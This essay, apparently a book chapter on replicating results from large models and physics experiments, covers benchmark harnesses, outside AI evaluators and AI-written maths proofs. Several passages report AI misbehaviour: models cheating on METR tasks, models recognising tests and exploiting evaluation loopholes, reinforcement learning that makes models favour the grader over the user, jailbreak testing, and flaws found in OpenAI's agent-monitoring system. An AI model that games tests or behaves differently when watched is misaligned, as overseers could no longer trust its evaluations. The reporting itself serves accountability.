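The same model can score differently on the same test depending on the harness, the software and settings used to run it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a test with a simple format of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The programs give the model different instructions and use different settings for how randomly it picks its words. With an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on these choices.

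The differences were not statistically significant, because 198 questions are too few. The chance error in a score of 77% is about 3 points. By the rule of thumb that showed how many runs a reinforcement-learning comparison needs, telling 74% from 80% would take about

16 × 0.77 × 0.23 / 0.06² ≈ 790

questions for each setting, though fewer if both settings use the same questions.

The harness matters far more when the model works as an agent. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on repairing 500 real software faults. When Epoch AI's researchers changed only the program that runs the agent and gives it tools, GPT-5's score moved by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. Developers also change their own set-ups, and *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic has done so in nearly every release since Claude 3.7. For Claude 3.7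 it ran 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 without that tool, and for Opus 4.6 it turned on the model's reasoning and averaged 25 trials. OpenAI once ran only 477 tasks because of technical trouble. A score of 70% on those would fall to about 67% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

The largest gap between two scores for the same model on a recent test comes from ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which does not depend on the developer. The model scored 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other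 models.

Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Epoch AI's researchers recommend using a common harness to compare models and the developer's best product to find out what the technology can do. They warn that a harness adjusted for each model may end up tuned to the test. An outsider who sees only the 99.9% score cannot tell how much of the extra 37 points would carry over to other long tasks.

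A model's score can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, since the estimate is higher if those attempts count as successes than if they count as failures. Two groups with the same recordings could therefore disagree by a factor of 24 without either making a mistake. METR did not consider the figures robust. A month earlier, it had warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which casts doubt on at least the two larger estimates.

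Releasing a model's parameters does not remove the problem, because most people pay a company to run the model for them. For GLM-4.6, another Chinese open-weight model, scores on GPQA-Diamond ranged from about 80% with some of these companies to below 40% with others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch AI's researchers counted failed requests as wrong answers, so part of the gap reflects unreliable service, but some companies also cut answers short or allowed less text than they had advertised. Michaelov and colleagues suggest cheap hosting as a way for poorer researchers to use open-weight models, but a hosted copy can bring the credit problem back, and researchers can be sure of avoiding it only by running the model themselves.

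Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for models from 2023 to 2025 with scores from its own runs, and most matched closely. These matches are independent confirmation and give no sign that developers usually inflate their scores. But GPQA is an easy case, since the harness has little effect on a multiple-choice test.

### Testers whom developers invite

Some outsiders test models before release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given them early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its development. It describes the work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. In its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government AI safety institutes, METR and other private groups among its testers. For o3, a model trained to reason before answering, these testers received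 early checkpoints and the versions OpenAI was considering for release.

Government institutes have one advantage over private groups, which is that they can draw on secret knowledge, about weapons for example. Otherwise they face the same difficulty, that they have limited time to look for behaviour that may be rare. The formula for the look-elsewhere effect applies here too. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 test conversations is

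1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000

or about 10%. With 30,000 conversations it would be about 95%.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more test conversations will not reveal the difference, just as measuring more neutrinos did not reveal OPERA's loose fibre.

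In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, an arrangement closer to the one between rival detectors. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic's tests put the models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

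Models trained to reason generally held up well, including against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more often. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic also found that o3 behaved better overall than its own Claude Opus 4, a result that is easier to believe because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest.

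The models in the exercise were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their release. Each company wrote its own tests, probably with its own models in mind, so it might be better at finding weaknesses it already knew about. Anthropic noted that no single team can explore every useful scenario, which is a good reason to have several. But neither company could examine how the other had trained its models, and rivals are unlikely to let each other do so.

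### Evaluators inside the companies

Nonprofits are easier to let in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had six days on site in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

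In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and see its internal systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this with "employee-like access". The terms that followed vary a good deal:

| Assessment | Staff and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort and on OpenAI's devices | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
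| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto, and only narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, announced in November 2026 | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, with staff whom OpenAI chooses | Public reports, which can explain the limits on the work |
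| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI has not released, and OpenAI can request redactions |

The METR and Redwood pilot had the most restrictive publication terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* recounts that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary ten weeks after the work ended. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and said they expected more transparency in future. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

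Anthropic's agreement with METR came after a dispute. Both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic settled on three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, examine a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators can see the evidence and report their conclusions. The public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable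 answer, but readers still cannot check the evidence themselves.

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. The second, which covered Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research, prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees who worry about a model may be the least likely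 to speak up. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the access.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce is taking no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That is hard to dispute on the published terms, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027.

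Some restrictions have good reasons. OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Publishing an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers. The rule against publishing results on unreleased models is harder to defend, because the public knows least about those models.

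### Examining a training run without repeating it

Customers and invited testers almost always test one finished or nearly finished model, on terms that its developer sets. Their tests can show what the model does, but not which part of its training caused it. Embedded evaluators can also study earlier stages of training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's earlier joint work with OpenAI, which showed that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what they think the grader wants over what the user asked for. Nobody could have found that trend by testing only the final model.

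In new assessments, METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it may help the company more than it informs anyone else.

Access to a developer's records resembles the access Berkeley investigators had when they searched the element 118 files, which rival laboratories never saw. Evaluators might similarly discover that a test was never run, or that training data contained the answers to a benchmark. They would struggle to find a fault that the developer's systems had not recorded, or one in records the developer had withheld.

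Outsiders also cannot find out what would have happened if the training had gone differently. A developer may claim, for example, that a new training method makes a model less likely to deceive its users. To replicate that claim, somebody would have to train comparable models with and without the method, which university researchers can do with small, fully open models. None of the published assessment plans includes training a second model of GPT-6 Astra's size, and METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes the model architecture needed to build a close copy.

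## Mathematics from an unreleased model

People can check a model's mathematical proof without seeing inside the model or even having an account with its developer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in October it released 722 manuscripts from the same internal model. The model was still not public at the end of November, so outsiders could not repeat the work, but they could read the proofs and check every step of some of them by computer.

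### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed within a finite time, called a singularity or blow-up. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B rule out a singularity, while C and D assert that one can occur.

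OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thread. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth external force pushes it, and its energy stays finite while its speed grows without limit. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof two days after the announcement, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

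The proof relies heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that they make a flow with a singularity by adding up infinitely many layers of flow that have none. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was too irregular to meet the prize's conditions. The remaining step was to keep the combined force smooth.

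### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean check of a new theorem has four steps:

1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem in Lean, along with definitions of every term in it.
2. They write a proof in which each step must follow from the definitions, the axioms or results that Lean has already checked.
3. Lean tests each step and rejects the proof if one fails. A writer can leave a gap by typing the keyword "sorry", so readers also confirm that no gaps remain and that nobody has added an axiom.
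4. A person compares the Lean version of the theorem with the original problem.

Anyone can repeat the third step on their own computer, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. The result doesn't depend on whether the model that found the proof has been released, or on how many times it failed first. Repeating this step is a stronger check than rerunning an old analysis program, which only shows that the same input gives the same output.

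The fourth step still needs a human reader. Lean would accept a proof that every real number whose square is negative is larger than a million, because no real number has a negative square. A theorem can also be true but weaker than its title suggests. In the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, if the Lean definition of a smooth force allowed a slightly irregular one, the proof might establish little more than Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's methods already could. But the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, so a specialist can read them closely without following the argument.

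### A Lean proof that differs from the written one

OpenAI released the Lean code as a formal version of the results in its written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they do not match. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean check does not guarantee that it is right.

They show how this can happen with a small example. Let

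p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, and was asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. GPT-6 Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, although the argument Lean was supposed to check was false.

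In OpenAI's paper, one lemma (a smaller result used to prove the main theorem) bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. For another estimate, both the bound and the method of proof differ between the paper and the Lean proof. The main theorem is unaffected, because Lean checked a proof that doesn't depend on the paper's versions of these results. But a mathematician who borrowed the lemma from the paper would be relying on a result that Lean hadn't checked.

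Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does accurately reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Two correct proofs would be good news, but people still have to check the written one by reading it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text into Lean. This worst-case result does not stop a specialist from comparing a particular theorem with its Lean version. *Unit* (2026), a paper about a new proof checker, suggests making the comparison easier by matching named steps in the formal proof to steps in a detailed written one.

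### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, on problems in number theory, geometry, computer science and other subjects. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the largest claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras.

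About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and promised to fix any errors quickly and add more Lean proofs over time.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more, in some cases repairing a proof or correcting a theorem. Together these are about 2% of the release, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because few people could have read much of the rest in a day. The withdrawals also show that related manuscripts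 may not confirm one another, since the same mistake can affect all of them.

Mathematicians have been slower to confirm results than to find faults. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean coverage in some fields may therefore be well below 42%. Buzzard expected acceptance to take time. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, which would have spared readers much of this work.

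Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that opinions still differed widely by late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard University thought the release marked the start of a new era. These judgements are compatible, because a proof can be correct but too badly written for anyone to learn from it.

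Outsiders can't do any of this when a developer withholds the proof as well as the model. On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results and published the model's output for two of them. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. OpenAI claims its model has proved that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, which is part of another Clay prize problem. It has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Holding back a doubtful proof is reasonable, but until the committee releases it, other mathematicians have no more reason to believe this claim than any other claim without a published proof.

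### What a proof cannot show about the model

OpenAI also presents these results as evidence of what its model can do, but a proof is much weaker evidence of that. A correct proof looks the same whether the model solved half the problems it tried or one in a thousand, and whether it worked alone or people guided it at every stage. Readers have to get the success rate and the amount of human guidance from the developer. The table draws on OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work, a cost estimate that one of its researchers gave Quanta Magazine, and two reports on the October release: Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* and The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

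| | Navier–Stokes | October manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | All open Clay problems and a few others, until staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes | About 4,000 problems |
| Human help | Staff assigned versions of the problem to different groups, gave agents an earlier proof, and passed ideas between groups | Nearly all from one agent answering one prompt; people edited at least one manuscript for readability |
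| Computing | About 130 billion output tokens, at a cost of several million dollars | The equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for an average result |

If each of the 372 groups answers one of the 4,000 problems, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of them. The figure of three hours of computing per result excludes failures. If the model spent as long on each failure, it used about 32 hours per published answer (4,000 × 3 / 372).

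The model's 3,600 failures do not weaken a proof that Lean has checked. This differs from the 750 GeV bump, where ATLAS and CMS physicists were more likely to find a chance peak because they searched in many places. The failures do matter for the manuscripts without a Lean proof. Suppose the model correctly solves 320 of the 4,000 problems and writes a wrong but convincing proof for 1% of the other 3,680. About 37 of the convincing proofs would then be wrong, or roughly a tenth. If the model could solve only 80 of the problems, the same 1% rate would make about a third of the convincing proofs wrong.

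Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, so that mathematicians can judge whether the successes were mostly easy problems that few people had tried. Several mathematicians suspect the model also chose some of the questions, because they were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. If so, a 9% success rate would be weak evidence of how well the model does on problems that people bring to it. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

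OpenAI has become more open about its failures since the summer. In August it announced ten results from an early version of Astra, at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not report how many problems it had paid to attempt but failed to solve. In September an advisory group of mathematicians asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind their results. For its October release, OpenAI published the number of attempts and estimates of the computing used, but not the prompts or the model's name.

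### Ideas the model may have seen before

A model cannot have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem, but its training data may have contained most of the ideas. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten of the August results had Lean proofs with no gaps. Scientific American reported that specialists then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had stated that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. The proofs were valid, but Lean does not check whether an idea is new.

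Unpublished ideas are harder to trace. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on problems close to Navier–Stokes with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids. OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August and started the Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved Clay problems. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas.

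OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. As evidence of independence, it points out that the proofs differ considerably and that its Euler result, unlike theirs, involves no outside force.

Comparing the proofs cannot settle the dispute. They could be similar because both teams built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and they could differ even if both started from the same hint. Someone would have to search the training data and the records of the agents' work, which only OpenAI holds. Even if OpenAI saw none of the other team's work, it learned from the rumours that these problems might be within reach, which influenced its decision to spend millions of dollars on them. A test of what the model can do alone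 would have to exclude that kind of help too.

### If the discovery were an enzyme

The same question about credit could arise in a laboratory science. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a university group replies that it had studied the enzyme for years and shared its findings with the model.

An enzyme is harder to check than a Lean proof because somebody has to make it and test it in a laboratory. But biologists could do that without access to the model, so they could replicate the biological claim in the ordinary way. Repeating the laboratory work would not show how much the model contributed, though. If the university group were right, the enzyme could be real even though the model did less to find it than the announcement implied. The best evidence of the model's contribution would be a full record of what the group told the model and what the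 model added.

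## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Biologists who doubt claims about a new enzyme can make it in their own laboratory and test it. But groups that checked an expensive machine or model nearly always had to use part of the original, or some of the material used to build it.

| Artifact | Independent | Shared | Who made the second check | What it showed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
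| LHC, with ATLAS and CMS | Detectors, data, calibration, analysis | Beams, much theory and software | Each other | Higgs boson confirmed; 750 GeV excess in both, then in neither | Same day; 8 months |
| OPERA | ICARUS's detector and underground clock | Beam, GPS link, most of the survey | ICARUS, and LVD with muons | Neutrinos no faster than light | 6 months |
| Tevatron, with CDF | Detectors and, at the LHC, the collider | Part of the theory | CMS, alongside ATLAS, LHCb and DØ | A lower W mass | Over 2 years to CMS's result; no fault found after 4 |
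| Berkeley's element 118 experiment | Accelerators, detectors, data | The reaction | GSI and RIKEN, then Berkeley colleagues | No element; fabricated chains | Months to the first null result; 26 months to the retraction |
| DAMA's crystals | Crystals, sites, data | Target material | ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 | No yearly rhythm | 28 years |
| LIGO and the EHT | Analysis software, teams | Recordings and calibration | Outsiders with public data | GW150914 stood; extra mergers; a rival image of M87* | 17 months for the noise claim; image still disputed in 2024 |
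| Small machine learning models | New or corrected code | Data sets, published descriptions | Raff; Kapoor and Narayanan | 162 of 255 papers worked; leakage explained some gains | Often years |
| Language models behind the scaling laws | Training runs, text | Basic model design | DeepMind, then Epoch AI | Models too large for their text; DeepMind's own fit faulty | 26 months, then 25 more |
| GPT-3, AlphaFold 3, DeepSeek-R1 | Code, training runs | Published designs, overlapping text or structures | Companies and universities | Close matches, gaps mostly unexplained | 2 years; 4 months; 2 months |
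| Closed frontier models | Tests, computer-checked proofs | The model, on its developer's terms | Customers, invited evaluators, mathematicians | Scores that vary with the harness; some faulty proofs | Days to months; no training run repeated |

Most of these cases are well known because somebody disputed them, so they can't show how often results from expensive machines and models are wrong. They are better evidence of how the checks worked.

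### What sharing does to a check

No case had a fully independent second check. GSI and RIKEN came closest, with their own accelerators, detectors and staff, but they still fired krypton at lead, as Berkeley had. *Designing for Reproducibility* (2019), a study of research practices at CERN, explains that the LHC collaborations work mostly independently so that they can verify findings. They still rely on the same collider for their beams.

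Sharing helps when two results disagree, because common errors cancel when physicists subtract one result from the other. Suppose again that each measurement has its own typical error of 9 units and a common error of 7. A gap of 40 units between two results is then 3.1 sigma. If the total errors were the same size but wholly independent, the gap would be only 2.5 sigma. ICARUS used OPERA's beam, and H1 and ZEUS recorded collisions from the same accelerator, so in both cases the disagreement was hard to explain away. Xenon detectors had much less in common with DAMA's, so DAMA's defenders could reply that dark matter might affect xenon differently.

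Agreement between two machines is less informative if they share errors, so a field that can afford only one more machine has to choose between a similar design and a different one. A similar machine is better for refuting a wrong claim, provided that the fault is outside the parts the two share. A machine of a different kind gives stronger support to a correct claim.

### Refuting a claim and finding the fault

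Second groups refuted claims more often than they found out what had gone wrong. New measurements have made CDF's W mass and DAMA's signal hard to believe, but nobody has established an error in either. LSND's excess of electron neutrinos is a similar case. Junk and Lyons report that combined data from four other experiments exclude the sterile neutrinos that could have explained it. They leave open whether the cause is a misunderstood experimental effect or some other physics.

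The people who found faults usually had the original apparatus, records or code. OPERA's team had the fibre-optic cable, Berkeley's investigators had the data tapes, and Kapoor and Narayanan had complete code for the civil war papers. Epoch AI recovered DeepMind's data from a figure. The main exception is OpenAI's scaling law, whose faults Porian's group traced without OpenAI's records. They could do this because OpenAI had published enough detail for others to rebuild the experiment at small scale. DeepMind had refuted the law with far larger runs, but blamed a cause that explained little of the gap between the two labs' results.

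OPERA's physicists also had the advantage of knowing the right answer. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (Giacomelli, 2013) describes a meeting in December 2011, days after Giacomelli's OPERA colleagues had found the fibre's extra delay. When they corrected for it, the neutrinos came out slower than light, as if they were heavy particles. A young colleague hoped aloud that there was no second error. A few days later the Strasbourg group found signs of the clock fault. Subtracting the 73-nanosecond fibre delay from the 60.7-nanosecond lead that OPERA first announced puts the neutrinos about 12 nanoseconds behind light, only slightly more than the stated uncertainty of about 10. A team with no expected value might have stopped after the first correction. Nobody has independent knowledge of the true W mass, so a physicist who finds one mistake in CDF's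 analysis will not know whether to look for another.

Researchers keep using a claim that others have refuted if no one has explained how it went wrong. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) traces the difference between CDF's earlier and later values mainly to decays into muons, and suggests that only new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data might resolve the conflict with other experiments. *Radiative corrections to the S, T, U parameters* (2025), a paper on a possible extension of the Standard Model, acknowledges that CDF's value fits badly with the other measurements but keeps it in case someone confirms it.

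### Agreement that misled

About ten experiments reported the Θ⁺ pentaquark from small samples. Neutrino physics has a similar case, the claim of a neutrino with a mass of 17 keV, which *Superluminal neutrinos* (Cartwright, 2024) compares with the OPERA case. Several experiments seemed to confirm the claim, including some by other teams. Null results and the discovery of a systematic error settled the matter after about nine years.

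OPERA's repeat with short pulses gave more precise data, but it failed as a check for a different reason, since the connector was still loose. Antonio Ereditato, who led the collaboration, recalls in Nautilus' *The Data That Threatened to Break Physics* that the early arrival was still there and that colleagues who had been very critical "had no more argument".

Results can also converge gradually. Junk and Lyons cite an analysis that plotted successive measurements of the same particle properties and found them correlated. Some experimenters may have steered towards the accepted number, but shared systematic errors could produce the same pattern, and the plots alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

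The agreements that deserve the most trust joined unlike kinds of evidence, as when other telescopes saw the light from LIGO's neutron-star merger.

### Who had a reason to check

How soon a result was checked depended on what the checkers stood to gain as well as on the cost. GSI spent accelerator time on element 118 within months because its physicists wanted to make the element. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to test a rule that would govern its own spending. Anyone with a desktop computer and the code could have found the leakage in the civil war papers, and any colleague at Berkeley could have looked for the three chains in the raw data. Both errors survived for years, although checking for them would have cost almost nothing.

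The DAMA case shows that reward alone is not enough to bring about replication. Rival groups wanted to test DAMA's claim for two decades but could not get enough sufficiently pure sodium iodide.

This limits what open data and shared code can achieve. They make checking cheaper, but somebody still has to want the answer.

### What is lost, by kind of error

Chance errors are the easiest to catch, because more data from the same machine can reveal them. ATLAS and CMS ruled out the 750 GeV excess this way. This check is unavailable when the machine can't run again, as with CDF, or when a developer trains its largest model only once and never learns how much the random seed affected its scores. Chance can also affect the second experiment. Martinez and colleagues explain that COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 are about equally sensitive, but a small upward fluctuation early in COSINE-100's data weakened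 its final result.

A second instrument can reveal a fault in the first if it does not share the faulty part. ICARUS's measurements of seven neutrinos cast doubt on OPERA's timing, and LVD's muon data showed that the fault began in 2008. Cartwright points out that a bad connection should weaken a signal and would not normally delay it, so the OPERA team had no particular reason to suspect the fibre. Without a nearby experiment's clock for comparison, such a fault can go unnoticed for as long as the apparatus keeps doing its main job.

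Blind analysis can prevent analysts from steering their choices towards a result they hope for, and reanalysis can catch such steering afterwards. Junk and Lyons describe a Stanford experiment that reported possible free quarks in 1981. Quarks carry a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge, and physicists had only found them bound inside other particles. The Stanford team levitated small niobium spheres, and 14 of its 39 measurements gave fractional charges. But the team had decided which runs to accept and which corrections to apply while looking at the resulting charge. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis with a hidden random number, and the team published no further results. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the fractional charges depended on the team's choices. Blinding would not have helped with the civil war papers, where researchers had prepared the data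 incorrectly and reanalysis of the code revealed the fault.

An error that comes from a shared assumption is harder to catch, because a second group that makes the same assumption will confirm the result. OpenAI, DeepMind and the builders of Megatron-Turing NLG all trained very large models on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and another model built the same way would have seemed to support that choice. DeepMind caught the mistake by varying model size and the amount of training text together, without assuming that the accepted ratio was right. Catching this kind of error therefore requires a different method, and the method helps only if the second group varies what the first group got wrong.

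Detecting fabrication requires the original records. Failed replications at GSI and RIKEN gave Berkeley a reason to investigate, but it found the false decay chains by checking its own tapes and log files.

### Knowing why a result holds

The cost of replication is also a problem when the original result is right. Meta and BigScience confirmed the main finding about GPT-3, but neither could afford to retrain a model with one choice changed at a time, so nobody can be sure which of GPT-3's features mattered. A developer who wants to improve on such a model has to copy features that may be useless or harmful. Porian's group could make more than 900 small runs, and its results led to advice on warm-up and optimiser settings that anybody can use.

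Other people also need a version they can change. AlphaFold 3's terms of use kept drug companies from using it in their work, so Boltz-1 mattered to them more as a tool than as a check on AlphaFold 3.

When a result is wrong, the work built on it is at risk. Theorists wrote dozens of papers about OPERA's neutrinos and about 500 about the 750 GeV excess. Cartwright defends those who responded to OPERA, arguing that theorists are badly placed to spot an experiment's unrecognised errors and that some of their work has value whatever prompted it. Her defence is reasonable for a claim that lasted less than ten months, but it would be weaker for one that lasted decades.

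### Whether internal review can replace outside replication

If few groups can afford a second build, a collaboration might instead check its own work thoroughly enough to make one unnecessary. The best evidence comes from particle physics. Junk and Lyons, both particle physicists, write that their field publishes reliable results nearly all the time. They suggest that long author lists may help, because thousands of members who worked on the detector but not on a particular analysis don't want their work to contribute to a false claim.

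Their view has some statistical support. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results* (2026) describes a 2019 study of ATLAS and CMS papers that had searched for new particles and set limits on them. That study tested whether the published uncertainty bands contained the observed limits as often as they should. The 95% bands did for both experiments, and so did ATLAS's 68% bands. CMS's 68% bands contained the limits more than 68% of the time, so CMS was, if anything, too cautious. But these papers reported no discovery, so nobody had much to gain from a flattering analysis.

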